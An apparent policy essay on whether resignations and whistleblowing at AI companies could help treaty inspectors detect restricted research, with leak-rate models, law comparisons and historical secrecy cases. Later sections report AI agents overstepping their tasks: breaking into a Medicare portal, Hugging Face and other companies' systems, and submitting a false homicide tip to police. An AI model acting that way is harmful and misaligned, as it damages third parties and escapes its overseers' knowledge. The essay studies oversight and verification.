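Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, as Fortune (2024) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

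Most of Leike's statement was a judgement about priorities, and a company can neglect safety without breaking any rule. But he also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. An auditor with access to the company's records could have compared the promise with what the team received, but no outsider had that access. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, so a competitor benefited from his criticism, but that would not have changed the records.

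### Caitlin Kalinowski

Kalinowski left OpenAI in March 2026 over its already public agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement before properly defining limits on how the AI could be used. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She added that she respected Altman and was proud of her team's work.

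OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This did not address Kalinowski's complaint, which was about how the company arrived at those limits. Dated drafts and minutes would show who was right. Altman's admission that the deal had looked "sloppy" gives her account some support.

The company also corrected reports of her seniority. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reports the company's statement that she handled hardware and operations within the robotics division, did not run the division and was not a researcher. A company has an obvious motive to make a critic seem unimportant, but an inspector would still have to ask what her role was, because a senior title does not guarantee that someone saw the negotiations.

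### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing pretraining research, the kind of work a treaty would probably restrict. In his post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his view that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

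These are forecasts and judgements, but the post also made one claim that others could confirm, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two serving employees largely confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

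Hubinger and Marks spoke out without resigning. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, so they evidently disagreed about what someone who believes this should do. An inspector who counted only resignations would have recorded Coxon's and missed the statement by Hubinger, who was more senior and still had access to the company's work.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would do so later under pressure. Few of his readers noticed this statement, though it was the most useful one he made for an inspector. It is evidence in the company's favour, and it is fairly credible because Coxon had just given up his shares to criticise the company. It covers only four months and only what a pretraining researcher could see. If Anthropic's rules had been a treaty, Coxon's resignation, the most widely read in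 the industry's history, would have slightly lowered the probability that the company was breaking them at the time.

Anthropic had not issued a response when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

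### David Robinson

Robinson was unusually well placed to disclose a specific failure. During his three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of leading models and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main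 example was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the company had disclosed.

He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. The comparison is strongest for irreversible failures, since trial and error works only if people survive the errors. It is less useful as a guide to day-to-day work, because engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail but often discover how a new model fails only by testing it.

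Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. That week OpenAI had also cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation suggests that the tests could still stop a launch, but it does not address Robinson's complaint about the pace of work that had brought the model so close to release.

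Hirschman's worry about exit applies strongly to Robinson's resignation. Robinson had spent years working on what OpenAI tells the public about its models' dangers, and someone who did not resign will now do that work.

### Whether Coxon's post changed anything

Within days of Coxon's post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He feared that rogue AI agents acting together might control the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman backed the call. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also credits Coxon with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk.

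The main evidence for Coxon's influence is the order of events, but other possible causes came earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had broken into real computer systems. Both had paused some of their work, and more than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) presented Amodei's appeal as a response to the cyberattacks. Coxon himself wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

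The News International reported the bill four days after the post. Senators from opposite sides of a dispute rarely agree on a text that quickly, so they had probably begun negotiating before the post appeared. Coxon's post may have given them a reason to go public, and it gave politicians a large audience. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of it.

Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's statement drew 6.1 million views in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days. Coxon passed 100 million within days with much the same message. He had some advantages, including the support of serving colleagues, but public opinion had also changed. Polls had turned against new data centres that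 February and March, and by September 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disapproved of building them rapidly.

Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. One can therefore learn a lot about the audience from the number of views, but almost nothing about whether Coxon was right.

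An effect on research is even harder to find. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, eleven days before the post, and there is no public sign that Coxon's resignation interrupted it. He may have helped persuade two chief executives to endorse a slowdown in public, but their endorsements do not show that their companies' research changed. To show that he constrained either company, someone would have to identify an experiment that it would otherwise have run.

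### How often researchers leave

People often leave AI companies, and for many reasons. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he thought his research would have more impact outside the company. At least seven OpenAI researchers moved to Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 without giving a specific reason, and that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week with an essay about advertising. Someone who is angry about safety may also be tired or have a better offer, and may not know which reason made them leave.

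In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that departures that year had cut the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to about 16. Fourteen departures in eight months gives a rough base rate of 1.75 a month. If people had left independently at that rate, four or more would have left in about one month in ten. But the departures were not independent, since Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week, so months with several departures were probably more common than that. An inspector should therefore expect such clusters even at companies that are not violating any treaty.

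Public resignations are much rarer. In the first ten months of 2026, Hitzig, Kalinowski and Robinson resigned from OpenAI with public criticism, as did Sharma and Coxon from Anthropic. Based on the staff numbers used in the calculations about *Pacing the Frontier*, the two companies together employed about 15,000 people, so roughly one employee in 3,000 resigned this way.

Per company, however, such resignations are fairly common. Five resignations in ten months at two companies average one every four months at each. At that rate, a company has about a 53 per cent chance of at least one public resignation in any three months, even if it is not breaking a treaty. Even if a company hiding restricted research were certain to have one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.53, or about 1.9. A resignation would then raise an inspector's estimate of the probability that the company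 is hiding such research from 5 per cent to 9 per cent.

This estimate uses only the best-known cases, and adding others would lower the ratio further. But a treaty might remove much of what these people were objecting to. If public resignations at law-abiding companies fell to one every four years, the highest possible ratio would rise to about 16. Inspectors would need years to learn the new rate, and until then they would learn more from reading what departing researchers say than from counting them.

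A researcher who resigns also loses access to the company's code and messages, so she can describe what it did before she left but not what it does next. Managers who expect her to talk can rename or move a project. But she no longer has a job to protect, and by resigning publicly she has shown inspectors whom to interview. Agreements she has signed may limit what she can tell them.

### What a departing researcher may lawfully say

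A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing private company information and usually still applies after the employee leaves. A researcher bound only by a confidentiality agreement can say that her employer is reckless but cannot publish the memo that convinced her. This may explain why public resignations contain many opinions and few checkable facts. The absence of such facts from a resignation does not show that the researcher had none.

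In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive material and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that everything depended on the kind of information. Giving a friend a training method and giving a regulator evidence of a danger could both break a company's policy, but the law may protect only the second. OpenAI has not said publicly which kind of material was involved.

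Thirteen current and former employees had asked for clearer rules in June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of them, and eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

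- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding shares;
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

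All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which supports their claim that they feared retaliation. The letter did not bind any company, but legislators have since taken up parts of it.

| Law | Status | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report a breach of the law | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act |
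| EU AI Act, together with the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Protection since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and job applicants, including former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, still in a Senate committee in June 2026 | Employees and contractors, including former ones | A breach of federal law involving AI, a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers able to act |

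SB 53's protections are narrow. Under *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill. It is also unclear exactly which employees count as responsible for safety risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Robinson almost certainly would have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, might not have. His warning about the whole industry may also have been too general to count as a "specific" danger.

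The law does give safety staff at large developers something like the second of the letter's four commitments. They can report anonymously within the company, which must update them every month and inform its directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press. But the law requires only this internal channel, whereas the signatories had also wanted one to regulators and independent experts.

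Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's can protect someone who goes to the press. They generally must first have reported the matter to the authorities and received no adequate response in time, unless the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office has run an online reporting channel since November 2025, several months before the legal protection applied.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people than SB 53 does, and for more kinds of disclosure. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double her lost pay, and no employment contract could take these rights away. Charles Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI workers from coming forward, and 22 organisations wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower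 Protection Act*. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action on it between then and June 2026.

### Whether breaking a treaty would count

SB 53 would do little to help a researcher who discovered restricted research at her company. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would not cover a covert project that had never exceeded 10^26 operations. Even at a covered company, a small experiment with a prohibited training method would rarely pose a specific danger to more than 50 people. The treaty would forbid such experiments because of what many of them might eventually lead to.

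The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It mostly leaves out research and development done before a company puts a model on the market, which is when most restricted research would happen. It also exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes.

The American bill would work better, because it covers any violation of federal law during AI development. But ratifying a treaty might not be enough to make restricted research such a violation. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the United States internationally but do not become enforceable in its courts until Congress passes a statute to implement them. If Congress made restricted research illegal, the bill would clearly cover reporting it. Without such a statute, the researcher would have to argue that her employer was ignoring a substantial and specific danger, and she might lose.

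None of the three lists an international inspector among the people a researcher may tell. A researcher in California could take her evidence to the attorney general with some protection, but if she gave the same file to a treaty body, her employer could dismiss her and sue. Reporting to domestic officials is adequate when a company is deceiving its government, but if the government is running the project, the officials the law allows her to approach may be the ones hiding it.

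Trade secrets create a further difficulty. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes information that would help a competitor copy a system from other confidential material, such as internal discussions and details of safety measures. This distinction works for most safety complaints, because a researcher can usually describe a danger without explaining how to build the product. It fails for restricted research, where the best evidence of a violation may be the training method. A researcher who published this evidence online would expose her employer, but she would also break the draft agreement's ban on publication and give the method to every other developer.

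## Whether silence is evidence of compliance

Inspectors watching AI laboratories under a treaty would usually see no protests, resignations or leaks. This silence is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a violation would have made such reactions more likely. If the staff of a secret project would have kept quiet anyway, their silence is no evidence either way.

Suppose for now that no one ever accuses a compliant laboratory. The likelihood ratio for silence is then the chance that everyone who knows about a violation keeps it secret.

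### A simple model of leaks

Suppose N people know about a violation, and each has the same small probability p of disclosing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that one of them is still silent after t years is about exp(−pt). The chance that all of them are is that number multiplied by itself N times, or exp(−pNt). So:

P(someone speaks) = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The expected number of disclosures over the period is pNt. Doubling the number of people (N), the number of years (t) or each person's likelihood of talking (p) doubles that number.

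*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for the number of people: 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini. Nobody has a good figure for p. The lower rate below, about 4 in a million, is estimated from famous secrets that came out. The higher rate, 1 in 1,000, is only an assumption about a more talkative workforce. In each case the inspector initially puts the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, then hears nothing for five years.

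| People who know | Yearly chance that each one speaks | Chance that someone speaks within five years | Suspicion after five years of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,254 | 4.09 in a million | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| 1,254 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.02% |
| 85 | 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 6.8% |

If there is a violation, the chance that all 85 people stay silent is about 0.65. Their silence therefore lowers an inspector's suspicion from 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to 6.8 per cent (odds of 0.65 to 9), which is not enough to justify ending the search.

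In the same model, pNt has to reach about 2.4 for silence to lower an inspector's suspicion from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. That takes just under two years with 1,254 people at the higher rate, 28 years with 85 people at the same rate, and about 470 years with 1,254 people at the lower rate. The result depends mostly on p, the number inspectors know least about.

### Where the leak rate comes from

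The lower rate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked Moon landing could not stay secret. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly rate per person |
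|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

In the model above, an even chance of exposure corresponds to a pNt of about 0.69. PRISM involved 30,000 people for six years, or 180,000 person-years. Dividing 0.69 by that gives a p of roughly 4 in a million.

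Grimes deliberately kept the leak rate low by counting the agency's entire staff, although far fewer people can have known about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be about thirty times higher. A low rate suited his argument that large hoaxes collapse, because they would collapse even sooner if people were worse at keeping secrets. It is also the cautious choice for an inspector deciding whether to rely on silence, and at that rate silence is almost worthless as evidence of compliance. By Grimes's calculation, about 2,500 people, twice the number who contributed to Gemini, could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

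At his highest rate, 245 in a million, the chance that at least one of 1,254 people would speak within five years rises from 2.5 to 78 per cent, and silence would cut a 10 per cent suspicion to 2.3 per cent. Both rates come from the same paper and method.

Grimes also makes a mathematical error. He calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, then uses it as the expected number of leaks, so that number can't exceed one a year however many people know. This makes no practical difference at his lowest leak rate. But for 1,254 people and a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, his formula gives a 97 per cent chance of exposure instead of 99.8, and silence would leave a suspicion of 0.3 per cent instead of 0.02.

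In the case where the conspirators gradually die, one of his curves for the probability of failure peaks at 38 per cent after 29 years and then falls. The curve cannot show the probability that the secret has ever come out, because a secret that leaked in year 20 has still leaked in year 40.

The most serious problem is that all three secrets came out. Secrets that people are still keeping would lower the average, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias and argues that his other cautious assumptions probably outweigh it. That may be true for the kinds of scandal he studied, but he offers no evidence that it is true for a state weapons programme, where the penalty for talking is far worse.

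Recent departures from AI companies suggest a higher rate. In the first ten months of 2026, five employees left OpenAI and Anthropic with public criticism, out of a combined staff of about 15,000, or roughly one in 2,500 a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one person would speak out within five years is 92 per cent in a group of 1,254 and 16 per cent in a group of 85. But those five criticised lawful conduct, mostly in general terms, and none exposed a hidden project.

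Project Maven is closer to what an inspector needs, because someone revealed a contract. The press heard nothing during the five months when few Google employees knew about it, then got the story about a week after it reached an internal mailing list. Even if all 85,000 Alphabet employees had read that list, Grimes's lowest rate would imply less than a 1% chance of a leak within the week. That rate is evidently too low for a controversial project at an American technology company. This doesn't show that 1 in 1,000 is right, since Maven too is famous because it leaked, and Microsoft's work for the same programme stayed quiet.

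### What the model leaves out

Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six possible layers of verification. They judge whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but find it unclear how effective they would be. Their effectiveness "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices", which correspond roughly to N and p. A government that wanted to hide a project would try to reduce both N and p, so it would not choose its staff at random from the people who built Gemini.

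It could reduce N by dividing up knowledge. Portnoy discusses an earlier argument that no government could keep every potential informant out of rocket manufacturing, since even Germany's relatively simple wartime V-2 had more than 80,000 parts. He replies that many of the people involved might not realise they were contributing to a violation, particularly in the Soviet Union, where even high officials knew only part of the picture. Similarly, a contributor to a large AI model who cleans data or tests the model for errors may not know which training method the company used. If only 20 of the 1,254 know that the method is prohibited, the chance that someone speaks within five years falls from 99.8 per cent to 10 per cent, even at the higher rate.

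Portnoy proposed that the treaty authority advertise in technical journals the processes, machines and materials that pointed to a violation, so that a worker who saw only one part of a project could recognise the violation. Inspectors could publish similar signs for AI, such as unexplained access to a large cluster or results that a permitted method could not produce. But a sufficiently detailed list would also show developers what to hide, and for some prohibited methods, publishing a description would reveal how they work.

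Managers can reduce p by choosing people who approve of the work or who have the most to lose by talking, and by moving doubters to other projects before telling them anything important.

Assuming that people decide independently can cause a larger error than either. Colleagues hear the same justifications, face the same penalties and watch one another. Suppose that in half of all secret projects each member has a 1 in 500 chance of speaking in a year, while in the other half nobody would ever speak, perhaps because they all believe that the rival country is cheating too. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000. But among 1,254 people, the chance that someone speaks within five years falls from 99.8 per cent to 50 per cent, and five years of silence reduces a 10 per cent suspicion that a secret project exists to 5.3 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. A longer silence would hardly reduce it further,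 because any project whose members were willing to speak would almost certainly have been exposed already.

Colleagues can also encourage one another to speak, as when serving Anthropic employees confirmed much of what Jacob Coxon had written in his resignation. This gives an inspector more evidence once somebody has spoken, but it does little to end a silence, because one person must still be willing to speak first.

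### When silence is a warning

People at law-abiding laboratories complain fairly often, although the calculations so far have assumed that they never do. An unusually quiet laboratory might therefore have screened out people likely to complain. On the 2026 figures, an ordinary company has a 47 per cent chance of going three months without a public resignation. If a company hiding restricted research had vetted its staff so well that its chance was 80 per cent, the likelihood ratio for three silent months would be 1.7. Silence would then raise a 10 per cent probability that a company was hiding such research to about 16 per cent.

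In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library and noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. He reached this conclusion independently of Soviet spies, who were already sending more direct evidence.

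His method worked because the physicists had been publishing freely, and a subject as exciting as fission would not normally have disappeared from the journals. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so an inspector would be less likely to notice if they published a little less. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make silence even harder to interpret, because it would forbid anyone to publish prohibited research. Researchers who had stopped that work and violators who were hiding it would both publish nothing about it, so an inspector could not tell them apart by their silence.

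### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best-known large violation of an arms control treaty suggests that Grimes's lowest rate can be too high as well as too low. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its work on the weapons the treaty banned, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Estimates of the peak workforce range from about 30,000 for Biopreparat alone to 60,000 or more for the whole programme.

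The convention came into force in March 1975. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior scientist to expose the programme from the inside, after defecting to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, followed him to the West in 1992. For 30,000 people and the fourteen and a half years before Pasechnik's defection, Grimes's method gives a rate of about 1.6 in a million, less than half of his lowest estimate.

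Probably far fewer than 30,000 people understood the whole purpose, so the rate among those who did was higher. Managers used layers of cover stories, which led some staff to believe they were working on vaccines or pesticides and others to believe they were preparing defences against an enemy's weapons. This should give an inspector little reassurance, because a programme can keep tens of thousands of people quiet by ensuring that most of them know nothing worth reporting.

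Even those who understood had a reason to think the work was justified. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that he had believed the United States had its own secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. If his colleagues believed the same, their decisions to keep quiet were not independent, since they could all have stayed silent because of the same false belief.

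Western governments had some physical evidence of a Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a breach, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and the argument lasted more than a decade. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the victims, but they published their findings only in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. An inspector who took the lack of insider reports as support for the official account would have been wrong throughout the 1980s.

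The convention had no inspectors, and Soviet citizens risked execution for treason. Pasechnik was able to escape because he was on a business trip to France. An American or British researcher today can call a journalist, so p would be much higher there than in the Soviet Union. But a treaty on AI research would also have to bind authoritarian states, and an inspector cannot use a leak rate from California to interpret silence in a state that imprisons people for talking to foreigners.

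### Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, who later argued that citizens should report violations, had kept a secret of this kind. He joined the Los Alamos bomb laboratory early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a nuclear weapon first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he asked to leave. He was the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds before it produced a bomb.

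American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He convinced them that they were mistaken, but agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, which was true but was not why he left. He first gave a full public account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, about forty years later.

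Rotblat campaigned publicly against nuclear weapons for three decades before he explained why he had left the bomb project. If someone that outspoken could keep quiet about his reasons for so long, an inspector should not assume that people with strong objections will announce them. Outsiders could learn nothing from his departure, since they saw only a physicist going back to Liverpool for family reasons. His departure also did not restrain the project, which tested a bomb seven months later.

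The register of scientists that he proposed in 1993 might have worked better. It would have shown that he and other nuclear physicists had left their universities for an undisclosed destination, well before he had any objection to express. Inspectors can track where researchers go even if none of them speaks, although a wartime government would be very unlikely to have supplied the entries.

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making, and the public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it. By then, at least four people at Los Alamos, a closely guarded wartime laboratory, had passed information to the Soviet Union, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. The laboratory had a few thousand staff by 1945 and had been running for about two years, so the rate was roughly one informant per 1,000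 people a year, which is the higher rate in the model.

The newspapers' silence was therefore a poor guide to what Moscow knew. An inspector with a confidential channel could likewise receive reports that never become public, so a lack of reports to the inspector would be better evidence of compliance than a lack of press coverage. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe are non-public channels of this kind. But Fuchs and Hall approached a foreign power because they sympathised with it or feared an American monopoly on the bomb, and few researchers are likely to feel as strongly about a treaty body.

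### Who knew about the incidents of 2026

In 2026 the public learned of several serious incidents at AI companies weeks or months after they happened. None of them broke a treaty, but each raises the question of who knew about it and whether they kept quiet.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one of them from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia,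 on 10 September.

For about the first eight weeks of the nearly three-month delay, there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agent had done. For the next four weeks, some of the security team knew, and no employee is publicly known to have told Australia or a journalist before the company wrote.

Those four weeks are the only part that tests anyone's willingness to speak, and the test is very weak. If 50 people knew, then even if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of speaking in a given year, the chance that one of them would have spoken in 29 days is 0.4 per cent, so their silence was to be expected. They may also have seen no need to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had intended to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. In *How we will do better for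 Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

When OpenAI did report the breach, its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived. Until then, the office would have seen exactly what it had seen since June, even though the government already had the report. Portnoy's test letters would have shown that the inbox worked, but not how long a warning took to reach somebody who could act on it.

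The false police tip is a clearer case of ignorance. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the company's notification to 7 October, 81 days later.

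According to a TechCrunch report relayed in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out. If that is right, it told the police within about three weeks of finding out. Two days after telling them, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this kind of behaviour without naming the organisations affected. The police had held the evidence in their website's records since July, but it was marked as spam and nobody had passed it on to them.

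Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says the company started searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (logs of what its models had done) but missed a batch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff came across that batch in August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in from January.

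| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | Employees known to have spoken first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | None |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October | None |
| Claude's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | None |

For most of each delay, N appears to have been zero, so no employee knew about the incident to report it. The last column is therefore not evidence that employees kept quiet out of loyalty or fear, and these cases don't show whether AI researchers would expose a violation they knew about. The short periods in which some staff did know add almost no evidence, because the companies were already preparing to disclose.

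They do show that a developer's systems can do something serious without any employee noticing. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed because no human staff could have read them all. If the record of an AI agent's prohibited experiment were among that many logs, better legal protection for whistleblowers would not reveal it. An inspector would need access to the logs, or at least proof that somebody had searched them.

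## Whether the signals would be reliable under a treaty

Before inspectors could rely on AI researchers to raise the alarm about restricted research, five things would have to be true:

1. Whenever a state or company breaks the treaty, some researchers or other staff know about it.
2. They recognise the work as a violation and disapprove of it.
3. Some of them speak up, despite their pay, their loyalties and the risk of punishment.
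4. Outsiders can tell a true alarm from one that is vague, mistaken or planted.
5. All this is about equally true in every country that has signed.

A violation leads to a useful alarm only if somebody knows about it, objects, speaks up and convinces the inspectors. If each of those steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time once the earlier ones had, only 41 per cent of violations would end in an alarm that inspectors believed. Conditions for speaking up also need to be similar in every country, because otherwise an inspector cannot tell whether a country with many complaints is breaking the treaty or just has staff who feel free to complain.

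### Who would still know about a violation

A large violation has many witnesses besides researchers. For an undeclared data centre, Baker and colleagues list its builders and guards, its chip and energy suppliers, and the finance and legal staff who handle the paperwork. Tampering with the monitoring equipment would take rare skills. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Only a handful of groups are very good at attacking hardware, and they know one another. Inspectors could plausibly talk to most of them.

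The best reason to doubt that there will always be so many witnesses is that AI systems may take over the research. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect.

Baker and colleagues expect organisations to still need leaders, data-centre staff and people to oversee what the AI systems do, even as other work is automated. But their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. A few machines in an office need no construction crew, and the leaders of a covert project are the people who ordered the violation. Automation would first remove the ordinary researchers and engineers, who have less reason than the leaders to protect the project.

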